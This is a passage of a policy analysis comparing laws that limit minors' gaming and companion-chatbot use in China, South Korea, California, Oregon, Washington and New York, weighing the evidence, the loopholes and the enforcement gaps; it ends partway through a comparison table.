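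The researchers credit the policy, but the study cannot establish that the policy was the cause. The first survey began in the month that the stricter limit took effect, so the study had no proper baseline, and it had no comparison group. The adolescents were also a year older by the end. The "addicted" group was those with the highest scores on the first questionnaire, and people chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. Some children may also have been reluctant to admit to illegal play.

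Yang and colleagues also cite national figures that put the share of minors playing less than three hours a week at 75% in 2022, up from 68% in 2021. If these figures are right, about a quarter still played at least three hours, the legal limit in an ordinary week. Most minors were already playing less than three hours in 2021, when the looser limit applied for eight months, so the stricter limit would have changed little for them.

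According to Yang and colleagues, children get around the checks by registering with a parent's identity card, tricking relatives into scanning their faces, or borrowing or buying an adult's account. Grandparents may hand over a phone without asking how long the child will play. The researchers did not count how many children did any of this, but 45% of the addicted group had no smartphone of their own, so many of them must have been playing on someone else's.

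Zendle and colleagues looked for indirect signs of new accounts and found that installations fell from 1.40 billion in the 11 weeks before the 2019 rule to 1.30 billion in the 11 weeks after. This is some evidence against a rush to open accounts in adults' names, but it doesn't show whether children used accounts their fathers already had. Such play also inflates official compliance figures. If Tencent counted minors by their registered identities, it would have counted a 12-year-old playing under her grandmother's identity as an adult.

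### South Korea's midnight ban

In November 2011, South Korea introduced a narrower rule that barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Because 16-year-olds were exempt, researchers could compare how internet use changed in the two age groups after the ban. For example, if use rose by ten minutes a day among older teenagers and by six among younger ones, they would estimate that the ban reduced use by four minutes a day. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as the spread of smartphones.

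In *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) analysed surveys of about 244,000 adolescents from 2011 to 2015. The shutdown policy was associated with 3.6 fewer minutes of internet use a day in 2012 and 3.2 fewer in 2013. By 2014 there was no clear effect, and the estimate for 2015 was an increase of 2.2 minutes, which could easily be chance. The researchers found no change in internet addiction or sleep.

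Another analysis, *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, used data from 2011 and 2012 and estimated that the ban added a minute and a half of sleep. It also estimated that the probability of internet addiction fell by 0.7 percentage points and the probability of being among the heaviest internet users rose by 1.6 points.

These averages include many children who never played after midnight. If 3% of children had been playing for two hours every night and all of them stopped, the average would fall by only 3.6 minutes. The early result could therefore reflect a large benefit for a few children. But it faded within three years, and neither study found more than a trivial gain in sleep, the benefit one would most expect from a midnight ban. The surveys measured all internet use, so they cannot show whether children went back to games or replaced them with videos.

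South Korea abolished the ban in 2021. Yang and colleagues give the reason as its being outdated and largely ineffective.

### The rules for companion chatbots

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Although called "interim measures", they are binding. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

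The measures cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in mainland China by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and communication style. They exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants that do not provide such interaction.

After every two hours of continuous use, operators must remind users to watch their usage time. English-language accounts of this rule differ. The news site Sixth Tone links it to users who seem over-reliant, and the legal site Just Security calls it a break reminder. Under the rule's text, it applies to all users, and the reminder is about time spent rather than taking a break.

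Because the Chinese rule covers all users, a child who has passed as an adult still gets the reminder. California's rule applies only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. But neither the Chinese measures nor California's law specifies how long a user must pause before the timer resets. The operator can deliver the reminder in a pop-up or in the conversation, where the chatbot's character could support or undermine it.

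Other articles bar operators from flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. When an operator detects signs of excessive dependence, it must tell the user prominently that the replies come from AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think this kind of notice could upset isolated users, and here it would go to the people they worry about most.

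A ban on making addiction a "goal" is hard to enforce, because an operator can say it wants people to enjoy the app. Chai, for instance, designed its reply filter to lengthen conversations, and its published method doesn't mention dependence. A regulator would probably need the operator's training data and test results to argue that aiming for longer conversations amounted to aiming for dependence.

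China's rule for companion chatbots requires operators to provide an easy way to leave and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword. Operators must not obstruct the exit by prolonging the interaction. This comes close to banning the cliffhangers and pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, though it is unclear whether an ordinary "I should go to bed" counts as a request to leave.

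For minors, the measures ban virtual partners, virtual relatives and similar intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion. Operators must identify minors and switch them to a special mode, with options for time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to see a summary of the child's use, receive safety alerts, block particular characters and restrict spending. Families choose whether to set time limits, so a 15-year-old whose parents set none can chat for as long as he likes. China is more lenient here than California's Adam's Law, which sets a maximum itself.

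### What changed from draft to final

*What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, on the website Geopolitechs, includes an English translation of the December draft. The final rules are stricter on romance and on users leaving, but weaker in several other areas.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | "Emotional interactions" | Sustained emotional interaction, with exclusions for work, study and customer service |
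| Two-hour notice | Prompts the user to stop for a while | Prompts the user to mind the time |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No partners or relatives; consent for other companions only under 14 |
| Simulated relatives for elderly users | Banned | No ban |
| Leaving | No obstruction | No obstruction, including by prolonging the interaction |
| User announces suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | Operator must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
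| Fines | No amounts | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Geopolitechs had questioned whether the draft covered general-purpose chatbots. The narrower scope partly settles this, but it is still hard to say whether the rules cover a general assistant that someone uses for company.

For minors, the rule is now stricter than the draft in one way and looser in another. The draft let a parent approve a virtual girlfriend for a 16-year-old, which is now banned. But a 14-year-old no longer needs consent for a companion that plays a best friend. Kim, Xie and Yang found that children felt close to a chatbot that was merely supportive, so a ban on virtual partners and relatives may not address much of what creates attachment.

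The maximum fine is about $30,000, a small sum for a large company, and it applies only where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Regulators can also suspend a service that refuses to correct a violation, which is a much greater threat.

Several companies acted before that. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing the custom characters users had made in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Xinhua reported in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that a third large service, Yuanbao, suspended similar features. Withdrawing the characters may affect minors' use much more than any reminder, but adults who used them without trouble also lose them.

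Dedicated companion apps remain available but have added new checks. Zhong (2026) tried several of them for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*. EVE and MoMood asked users whether they were 18, and anyone who said yes had to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some apps locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which the measures do not require. Yao Rong, a professor of education, told Zhong that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not by themselves prove that an operator has done its duty, because the product may still be designed to prolong use.

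### Evasion and substitution

A child evades a limit by posing as somebody else, usually an adult. The sign-up process, as Zhong describes it, would not stop a teenager who knows his mother's name and identity number. Evasion would also do more harm on a companion app than in a game. A boy who uses his grandfather's account gets more time in a game, but on a companion app he would also get access to the romantic characters that the measures keep from minors, and his parents would not receive alerts.

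Privacy may discourage some teenagers from using a parent's account, since few would want to confide in a companion on an account that the parent might open. It would not discourage a teenager who registers a new account in an adult's name and keeps the password.

Substitution means replacing the restricted product with another one. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese minors spent more time on short videos once gaming was restricted. Whether such a switch means a rule has failed depends on the harm it was meant to prevent. A girl who watches videos until 2 a.m. instead of talking to a virtual boyfriend gets no more sleep, but she may be less attached to a character. If she moves to a small companion app that doesn't follow the rules, she gets no more sleep and is no less attached. She could also easily switch to a general assistant, since she can talk about her problems with it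 too and the measures may not cover it.

Children can ignore the reminder and keep chatting, so it gives them little reason to do either. The reminder is therefore less likely than a time limit to push them towards worse products, but also less likely to change how long they chat.

### What a proper evaluation would need

An operator's own records could make a failed limit look successful. Suppose under-18s on an app average 60 minutes a day, and a new limit cuts the time on their accounts to 20. If they spend 20 of the remaining 40 minutes on adults' accounts and 10 on other chatbots, their real use has fallen only to 50 minutes. The operator would report a drop of 67% when the true drop was 17%.

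To find the true figure, researchers would need to verify children's ages independently of their accounts and follow each child across apps. Monitoring software on the child's phone, like the Aura app in the United States, can do both. It would miss children who borrow a relative's phone, so researchers would have to ask about that in a confidential survey. They would also need to measure sleep, time with friends and dependence to learn whether any reduction did the children good.

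The evaluation would also need data from before the rule and a comparison group. For the special mode, researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after July 2026, much as the Korean studies used the cut-off at 16. The two-hour reminder is harder to study because it took effect for users of all ages on the same day. Operators could randomly assign users to get it after either one hour or two, which the measures appear to allow.

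Companion services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit safety assessments to provincial regulators that cover how long people use the service and how old they are, so some data on usage and age should already exist. The assessments would be a useful start if regulators shared them with researchers, but children registered as adults would still appear in the wrong age group.

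## Adam's Law: one hour a session and two hours a day

From 1 July 2027, California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to end minors' chats by default after an hour of continuous use and after two hours in a day. Only a parent can change those limits. Under SB 243, a teenager can dismiss the break reminder and keep chatting. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its official name, Adam's Law, commemorates Adam Raine, a teenage ChatGPT user.

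### How the bill came about

Adam, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice about suicide, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, presents ChatGPT's "coaching" of Adam as fact, but it is the family's allegation. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, so courts may examine the company's conduct before the law's main duties take effect.

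The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. It would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared the bill would amount to a ban, and he promised to work on another in 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, blamed industry lobbying for its defeat. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), published by her office, she accused OpenAI of putting "usage-maxxing" ahead of safety.

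Three months later OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, merged their competing ballot measures into one (Common Sense Media, 2026). Child safety groups objected to the merged measure and to how it had come about, and the two organisations put it on hold. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

OpenAI then urged Newsom to support the bill in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), and O'Leary (2026) repeated the case publicly in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. Both documents praise tools that let parents limit their children's use, but neither mentions the one-hour and two-hour limits.

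The letter to Newsom is dated 28 August, the day the Assembly last amended the bill, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that those amendments narrowed families' right to sue, and that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the changes. The bill passed the Assembly 64 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 0.

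### The default settings

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted. It requires four default settings for minors.

| Default | Under 16 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous session | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total per day on one operator's companion chatbots | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Push notifications | Off | Off |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off | Off, unless the operator has effective safeguards |

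A parent who links an account to the child's can change all four settings, and the law does not cap the time a parent may allow. If no parent has linked an account, nobody can change the settings. Operators must promote the controls to parents and let parents of children under 16 block access entirely.

The late-June version of the bill would have blocked notifications only at certain hours, which TechNet listed as midnight to 6 a.m. and school hours. The final rule is stricter and simpler. It should stop a companion from sending teenagers messages that urge them to come back, although the app can still greet them warmly when they return.

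The final law has a looser memory rule than the June version, which would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and saves students from restarting long projects. The final law lets a chatbot keep information it needs for a child's safety or preferences, including educational settings.

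Users aged 16 and 17 can also reopen saved chats, if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The operator may turn on full memory for them if it has controls that prevent memory from weakening the chatbot's safety measures, for example by reviving an earlier conversation about a dangerous subject. With these exceptions, the rule mainly stops a chatbot from using what a child confided in earlier conversations to seem closer. The aim is sensible, but Kirk and colleagues' trial found no detectable effect of memory on adults' emotional health, so the rule may achieve little by itself.

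Operators must also provide "usage reminders" and periodically repeat the AI-status notice during long interactions. The law sets no interval for either. A reminder ten minutes before the cut-off would let a child finish a story or say goodbye, but an operator could choose a less useful time.

### What the limits allow

The twin sister from the SB 243 example, with her six 50-minute sessions, never reaches the one-hour limit, but the daily limit stops her 20 minutes into the third session. Her brother, who would otherwise chat for 190 minutes without a pause, has to stop after 60. He can then have another hour, but the law doesn't specify how long he must wait first. If a two-minute pause is enough to start a new session, the hourly limit is little more than a compulsory break.

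The law also doesn't define a day for the two-hour limit. If an operator resets the count at midnight, a minor could finish Monday's two hours just before midnight, start Tuesday's just after, and chat until about 2 a.m. on a school night without exceeding any limit.

The two-hour daily limit applies to a child's combined use of all the companion chatbots that one operator controls. A 15-year-old who uses two apps from the same company gets two hours in total, but with apps from three companies she gets six. The law doesn't require the companies to add up her use between them. That would need a shared record of which chatbots each child uses, which many families would find more intrusive than the chatbots.

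If the same girl has no linked parent account and uses only ChatGPT, she gets two hours a day, and neither she nor OpenAI can extend that on the night before an exam. A classmate whose father has removed the limit can chat all night. On a literal reading, the girl's position would be the same if she were 17 and legally independent of her parents, because she would still be a child under the law but her parents would no longer qualify to change her settings.

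The time limits do not cover reward features. A daily streak, for example, takes only a minute to maintain, so a two-hour limit would not weaken it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked legislators to ban unpredictable rewards for children, but the final law contains no such ban.

### Finding out who is a child

Unlike SB 243, the new law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that app operators will get much of this age information from the user's phone. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) to the app. An operator that receives this signal cannot claim that it didn't know the user's age bracket.

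The signal often won't reach chatbots that people open in a web browser. For those, operators must meet a standard that California's Attorney General proposed in May 2026 and was due to complete by the end of the year. The proposal allows facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a birth date that the user types in.

The device's age signal is accurate only if someone entered the correct age. A 12-year-old who inherits her grandfather's tablet, with his account still on it, would count as an adult and lose every protection for minors.

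Operators that treat everyone as a child must apply the two-hour limit to adults too, until they know a particular user is an adult. Few companies with paying adult customers are likely to choose that. They can instead exclude minors, in which case they only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it. For a small company this may be much cheaper than complying with the rest of the law, so some minors could lose access altogether, which is the result Newsom said he wanted to avoid when he vetoed AB 1064.

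### Assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits minors must assess whether it could cause them physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy or unlawful discrimination. It must document what it does to reduce those risks and publish a child safety policy. But it doesn't have to measure whether the time limits reduce children's total use or improve their sleep.

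An independent auditor must later check whether the operator complies. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most dedicated companion apps. The full audit reports are confidential, but the Attorney General can request one for cause and operators must publish a summary. The June version would also have given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required a yearly public report. The final law does neither, which will make it harder to find out whether the law works.

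| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age determination; repeal of SB 243's duties towards known minors |
| 1 July 2027 | Time limits, other defaults, reminders and risk assessments |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first tests of whether children and parents can find and use the controls |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of large operators already on the market |
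| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for smaller operators |

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that carelessly left notifications on for 10,000 children could face a penalty of up to $50 million. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A mother whose son chatted for three hours because the two-hour daily limit failed would have to show that the extra hour harmed him.

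### Six months without a reminder rule

TechNet complained in 2026 that operators would have to follow both SB 243's reminder every three hours and the new bill's "periodic" notices. The Assembly committee suggested aligning them. Successive summaries of the bill on CalMatters (2026) and LegiScan's dates indicate that legislators responded in August by deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors.

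The start dates in Adam's Law don't appear to be aligned. The sections containing the new protections each begin on 1 July 2027, but the section deleting the old ones has no start date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. On the text of Adam's Law alone, California will not require operators to show minors a break reminder in the six months between those dates.

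SB 243's other two duties towards known minors, to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to guard against sexual content, lapse as well. Losing the safeguard against sexual content matters more than losing the break reminder, which may not have changed much. Operators must still have procedures for suicidal users and tell users that the chatbot is AI if they might reasonably mistake it for a person. Other laws on sexual material still apply. The legislature could close the gap with a single sentence.

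Under the age rule, operators must find out which users are children from January, but the protections for those children don't start until July. Operators can keep their reminders on in the meantime. If some switch them off, comparing minors' sessions before and after could provide the first good evidence of whether the reminders worked.

### The case for a default limit and the case against

Padilla argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that companion chatbots hold young people's attention at the expense of their relationships with other people. If so, leaving a 13-year-old to decide when to stop is a poor way to respect her choices. Some of the teenagers who wrote about Character.AI on Reddit had repeatedly decided to quit and then returned. A limit could help teenagers like them act on that decision.

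Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom said at the signing that parents "can't compete with the algorithms". He was announcing 13 bills, including one on social media, but the argument also applies to chatbots. A father who works nights cannot supervise his son's use, and he may never find the settings page. Supporters of the bill argued that strict defaults protect children whose parents can't keep up with every new control.

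The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, makes the fullest case against time limits. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls government-set limits a "blunt mandate" that undermines parents, burdens companies and expands age checks. She argues that a chatbot that harms one child may help another, and that parents know their own children better than a legislature does, so she would give parents good controls and let them decide. She adds that children can get around a limit by opening more accounts or borrowing someone else's.

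Adam's Law lets parents change every limit, so it is closer to Ambrose's approach than it first appears. The two differ on what should happen when a parent does nothing. Adam's Law then limits the child to two hours a day, while Ambrose's approach would set no limit. The stricter default seems better for children whose parents are just busy, since a parent who objects can change it in minutes. It is harder to defend for teenagers who have no parent willing or able to link an account, because they can never change it.

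Adam's Law gives older teenagers more freedom over memory, but its time limits are the same for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticised a federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, on similar grounds, saying it treated a high school senior like a child in elementary school. Adam's Law could have let 16- and 17-year-olds raise their own limits without a parent's permission, but only after a day's delay, to guard against impulsive late-night decisions.

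### Privacy and support in a crisis

Only a linked parent can extend the limits, so a teenager who wants more time must accept more parental oversight. Ambrose points out that young people use chatbots to discuss their sexuality, health or relationships when they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home. A gay 16-year-old with hostile parents could keep his account separate and accept the limit of two hours a day, or link it and worry about what his parents might learn. He may not know that linking does not in itself require the operator to show them his conversations.

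The best reply to the privacy concern is that some secrets are dangerous to keep. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to them. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it either to notify a linked parent or to give the child direct access to a crisis line such as 988. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the final text lets them choose the crisis line instead. Operators must tell the child about any alert, and they need not alert a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. This is a reasonable compromise, since it limits the breach of privacy to emergencies.

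The time limits themselves contain no exception for emergencies. A boy who spends two hours revising with ChatGPT in the afternoon has no time left if he wants to talk late that night. Ambrose stresses that chatbots are available when friends and family are not, and that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. In Reason's *Lawmakers want to shield kids from AI chatbots* (2025), she argued that encouraging beneficial uses was as important as reducing harm.

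That doesn't mean the chatbot should keep talking to him. If the Raines' allegations are true, more conversation was bad for their son. An operator could keep a crisis-line button on the locked screen and have the chatbot help a distressed user reach a person before the session ends. The law is unclear on whether the operator may let that conversation run past the limit. Legislators should have settled this, because children in distress are among those most likely to be using a chatbot late at night.

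### Limiting time or changing what chatbots write

Much of the harm alleged in the Raine case came from what ChatGPT wrote, and it could have written the same things within a two-hour limit. TechNet argued that operators should base safeguards on each product's risks instead of applying the same hours to every chatbot. Neither the Assembly committee's analysis nor the studies of playing-time limits in China and South Korea provide evidence for setting the limits at one hour a session and two hours a day.

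Supporters can answer that prolonged conversations make chatbots more likely to drift into unsafe replies, which is how the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) defends time and memory limits. But the final version of Adam's Law limits sessions, while the June version limited each "single conversation". A 17-year-old can stop after an hour, reopen the same chat after a short pause and continue with all the earlier messages still there. If drift is the concern, the operator should start a fresh conversation after the break.

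A stronger argument for the time limit is that it still works when other safeguards fail. Adam's Law also bars chatbots from many kinds of harmful conduct towards minors, but an operator will never catch every bad reply. A limit reduces how many of those replies a child sees in a day, and an auditor can check it much more easily than the tone of private conversations.

Ambrose expects legal challenges on the ground that time limits restrict access to speech. The Assembly committee's staff think the First Amendment lets a state stop an AI that is "operating on its own". They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's output becomes less connected to human choices. But a time limit also stops teenagers from sending messages to the chatbot, and those messages are speech too.

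The hardest problem is that the law's time limits also count homework. The law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, and Eichen and Leong think this definition will probably cover some general-purpose assistants. An hour of algebra with such an assistant would count the same as an hour with a simulated friend. An operator could avoid this by building a separate study tool that cannot sustain a relationship, which would arguably fall outside the definition. The limits would then still apply to the use that worries legislators most, but not to homework done with the study tool.

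## Rules against rewards, guilt and flattery in Oregon, Washington and New York

Three state laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 restrict the methods a chatbot may use to keep minors talking, but set no time limit. Oregon bans rewards meant to prolong use. Washington bans "manipulative engagement techniques". New York bans twelve features, many of which make a chatbot seem like a person or a friend. California's Adam's Law combines its time limits with a similar list of banned conduct, which takes effect in July 2027.

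### Which chatbots each law covers

Oregon has the narrowest definition of a companion. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), as enacted, defines it as a system designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It must do all three. A chatbot that never asked unprompted questions about emotional topics would therefore seem to fall outside the law, even if it gave users daily gifts and pleaded with them to stay.

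Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. California's definition, which Adam's Law takes from SB 243, adds that the system must be capable of meeting a user's social needs. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), suggests that this phrase may widen the definition, but the phrase reads more naturally as an extra condition, which would narrow it. Both states' definitions depend on what a system can do, so FPF warns that they could cover tutoring systems and general assistants that were not designed for companionship.

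New York's definition is much wider. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system does not have to remember anything or be capable of a relationship, so the law covers ChatGPT even when a pupil uses it only for chemistry.

All four laws exclude some business tools, such as customer service bots, but they differ on educational tools. Oregon excludes software that operates solely for education. Washington excludes narrow school tools that support the curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship. New York has no exclusion for education, although a research tool that can't discuss anything else may qualify for another exclusion.

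*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

### Oregon's ban on rewards

Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from delivering to a minor a system of rewards or affirmations whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the user spends with the companion. The rule applies to rewards and affirmations delivered "either on a variable schedule or otherwise".

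The duty begins when an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Gluck, in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart published by FPF, thinks operators will probably have to act on signs of a user's age. For example, a user who complains about her eighth-grade teacher has given such a sign, even if she registered as an adult.

The duty to take "reasonable measures" is softer than the one in Oregon's original bill, which would have prohibited operators from causing a companion to deliver such rewards at all. The change matters most for affirmations, because a language model may produce them without anyone planning it. It does little to excuse a points system, because someone has to build one.

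The reward clause applies to rewards delivered by the companion. It doesn't mention the platform, whereas other parts of the law refer to a "companion or artificial intelligence companion platform", where the platform is the app or website around the chatbot. An operator could plausibly argue that legislators left the platform out on purpose, so a badge on the app's profile page is legal while the same badge from a character in the chat is not. A court might reject this argument because it would make much of the clause ineffective.

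The reward must also be part of a "system", which probably excludes a single birthday present. The word "affirmations" means the clause covers words as well as points and cards. If a companion tells a boy how brave he is every time he reveals a secret, and the operator trained it to do so because the praise leads him to reveal more, the clause seems to apply.

The ban covers rewards on fixed schedules as well as variable ones. Gluck's chart describes it as covering "variable rewards", but the words "or otherwise" remove that limit. This matters because many of the rewards in companion apps, including Replika's levels, come at predictable points.

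The final element is purpose, which under the law can be either maximising time or reinforcing behaviour. The second is far broader because the clause doesn't specify which behaviour. Read literally, it would cover a companion that gives a child a gold star for finishing a worksheet. A court could limit the phrase to behaviour that serves the operator, but legislators could have avoided the doubt by writing "reinforcing use".

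Two other practices are also banned. When a minor indicates a wish to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account, the companion must not reply with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. It must also not misrepresent its identity, capabilities or training data in any important way. The second ban might cover a companion that falsely denies having been trained to keep users talking, though a training objective is not strictly the same as training data.

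### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's law requires reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, which it describes as causing the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". The duty applies when the operator knows that the user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed to minors. The law gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
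- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave or cut down
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently
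- soliciting gifts or purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship.

The list does not include points, streaks or cards. The word "including" introduces the list, so other techniques can count, but a regulator would have to connect them to an emotional relationship. That would be fairly easy with Grok's relationship level, which rises when users please their companion, but much harder with coins that an app gives everyone for logging in.

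The purchase rule has a similar limit. It would bar an app from telling a teenager she will lose her virtual boyfriend unless she buys a necklace, but probably not from selling her random draws for rare cards, as long as the app doesn't suggest that the relationship depends on them.

### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. She said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

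Several of the twelve "unsafe" features concern how a chatbot presents itself. It may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character. It may not imply that it is an authority figure or has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or deceive minors about being a machine. The rule on fictional characters could end much of the role-play that teenagers value on apps like Character.AI, because a character such as a wizard is alive in the story. The rule on professional relationships could stop a study tool from calling itself "your tutor".

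The law bans flattery and sycophancy, unprompted questions or comments about a minor's emotions, and encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from people or avoid professional help. It also bans sexual content and the promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse. The attorney general can ban other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Under the memory rule, a chatbot may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters if it obtained that information more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". The twelve-hour limit therefore matters only in sessions that last longer than twelve hours. The law does not define a session, but if reopening the app starts a new one, a girl who mentions her parents' divorce at 4 p.m., closes the app and reopens it at 4.20 is talking to a chatbot that may no longer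 use what she said.

New York does not expressly ban rewards. Its one rule on engagement covers outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. An operator could train a chatbot to maximise conversation length, as Chai did, without breaking this rule, provided the chatbot's outputs did not override those guardrails.

New York also does not excuse operators that took reasonable measures. But it bans "design features" that generate the listed outputs, so an operator could argue that one flattering sentence among millions is a mistake rather than a feature. The law does not specify how often a chatbot must produce such an output for it to count as a design feature.

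### The conduct list in Adam's Law

Adam's Law, as published on GovBuddy, requires reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of conduct by chatbots. Two closely follow Washington's rules on discouraging breaks and soliciting purchases. Others include simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, and claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship. The list also includes encouraging a child to hide usage or get around parental controls.

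California defines excessive praise slightly more precisely than Washington does, as praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". This distinguishes "Well done" after a correct answer from "You're the cleverest person I've ever met".

The list does not include points, streaks or reward schedules. Adam's Law bans dark patterns only in the interfaces for its own protections, such as parental controls, so the ban would cover hiding the time-limit settings but not giving out random cards. The law therefore does not restore the ban on unpredictable rewards that legislators removed from SB 243 in 2025.

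### Points and rewards in other states

Tobey and colleagues surveyed twelve states and found that ten impose extra duties towards minors. Only Rhode Island's law and New York's earlier law, from 2025, lack them. The duties generally include measures against maximising engagement, for instance through points or rewards.

Not all ten states ban points. California's SB 243 has no such ban, and Washington restricts manipulative engagement without naming rewards. Besides Oregon, a rule on points or rewards is likely in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, though its reach may differ.

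Unlike most of the other states, Connecticut forbids operators to offer minors a companion at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Operators there have to consider what a chatbot could do before releasing it to minors, whereas operators in Oregon can release it and take reasonable measures to control it. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026 that may shape how that state enforces its law.

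### Six examples under four laws

Suppose a 14-year-old has given her real age to a companion app that all four laws cover, and no parent has linked an account. Six things happen over a week:

- The app's profile page awards her a badge for seven days of use in a row.
- A character gives her a free collectible card after some of her messages, at random.
- When she says good night, the character replies, "Please don't go, I'll be lonely."
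- On another evening it tells her, "Come back tomorrow and tell me how you feel."
- It says "Well done, you solved that by yourself" about her homework, which is true.
- On Wednesday it asks how she is coping with her parents' separation, which she mentioned on Monday.

The operator added the badge and the cards to increase use. The table gives the most likely result under each law once it is in force.

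| | Oregon | Washington | New York | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streak badge | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed | Unclear |
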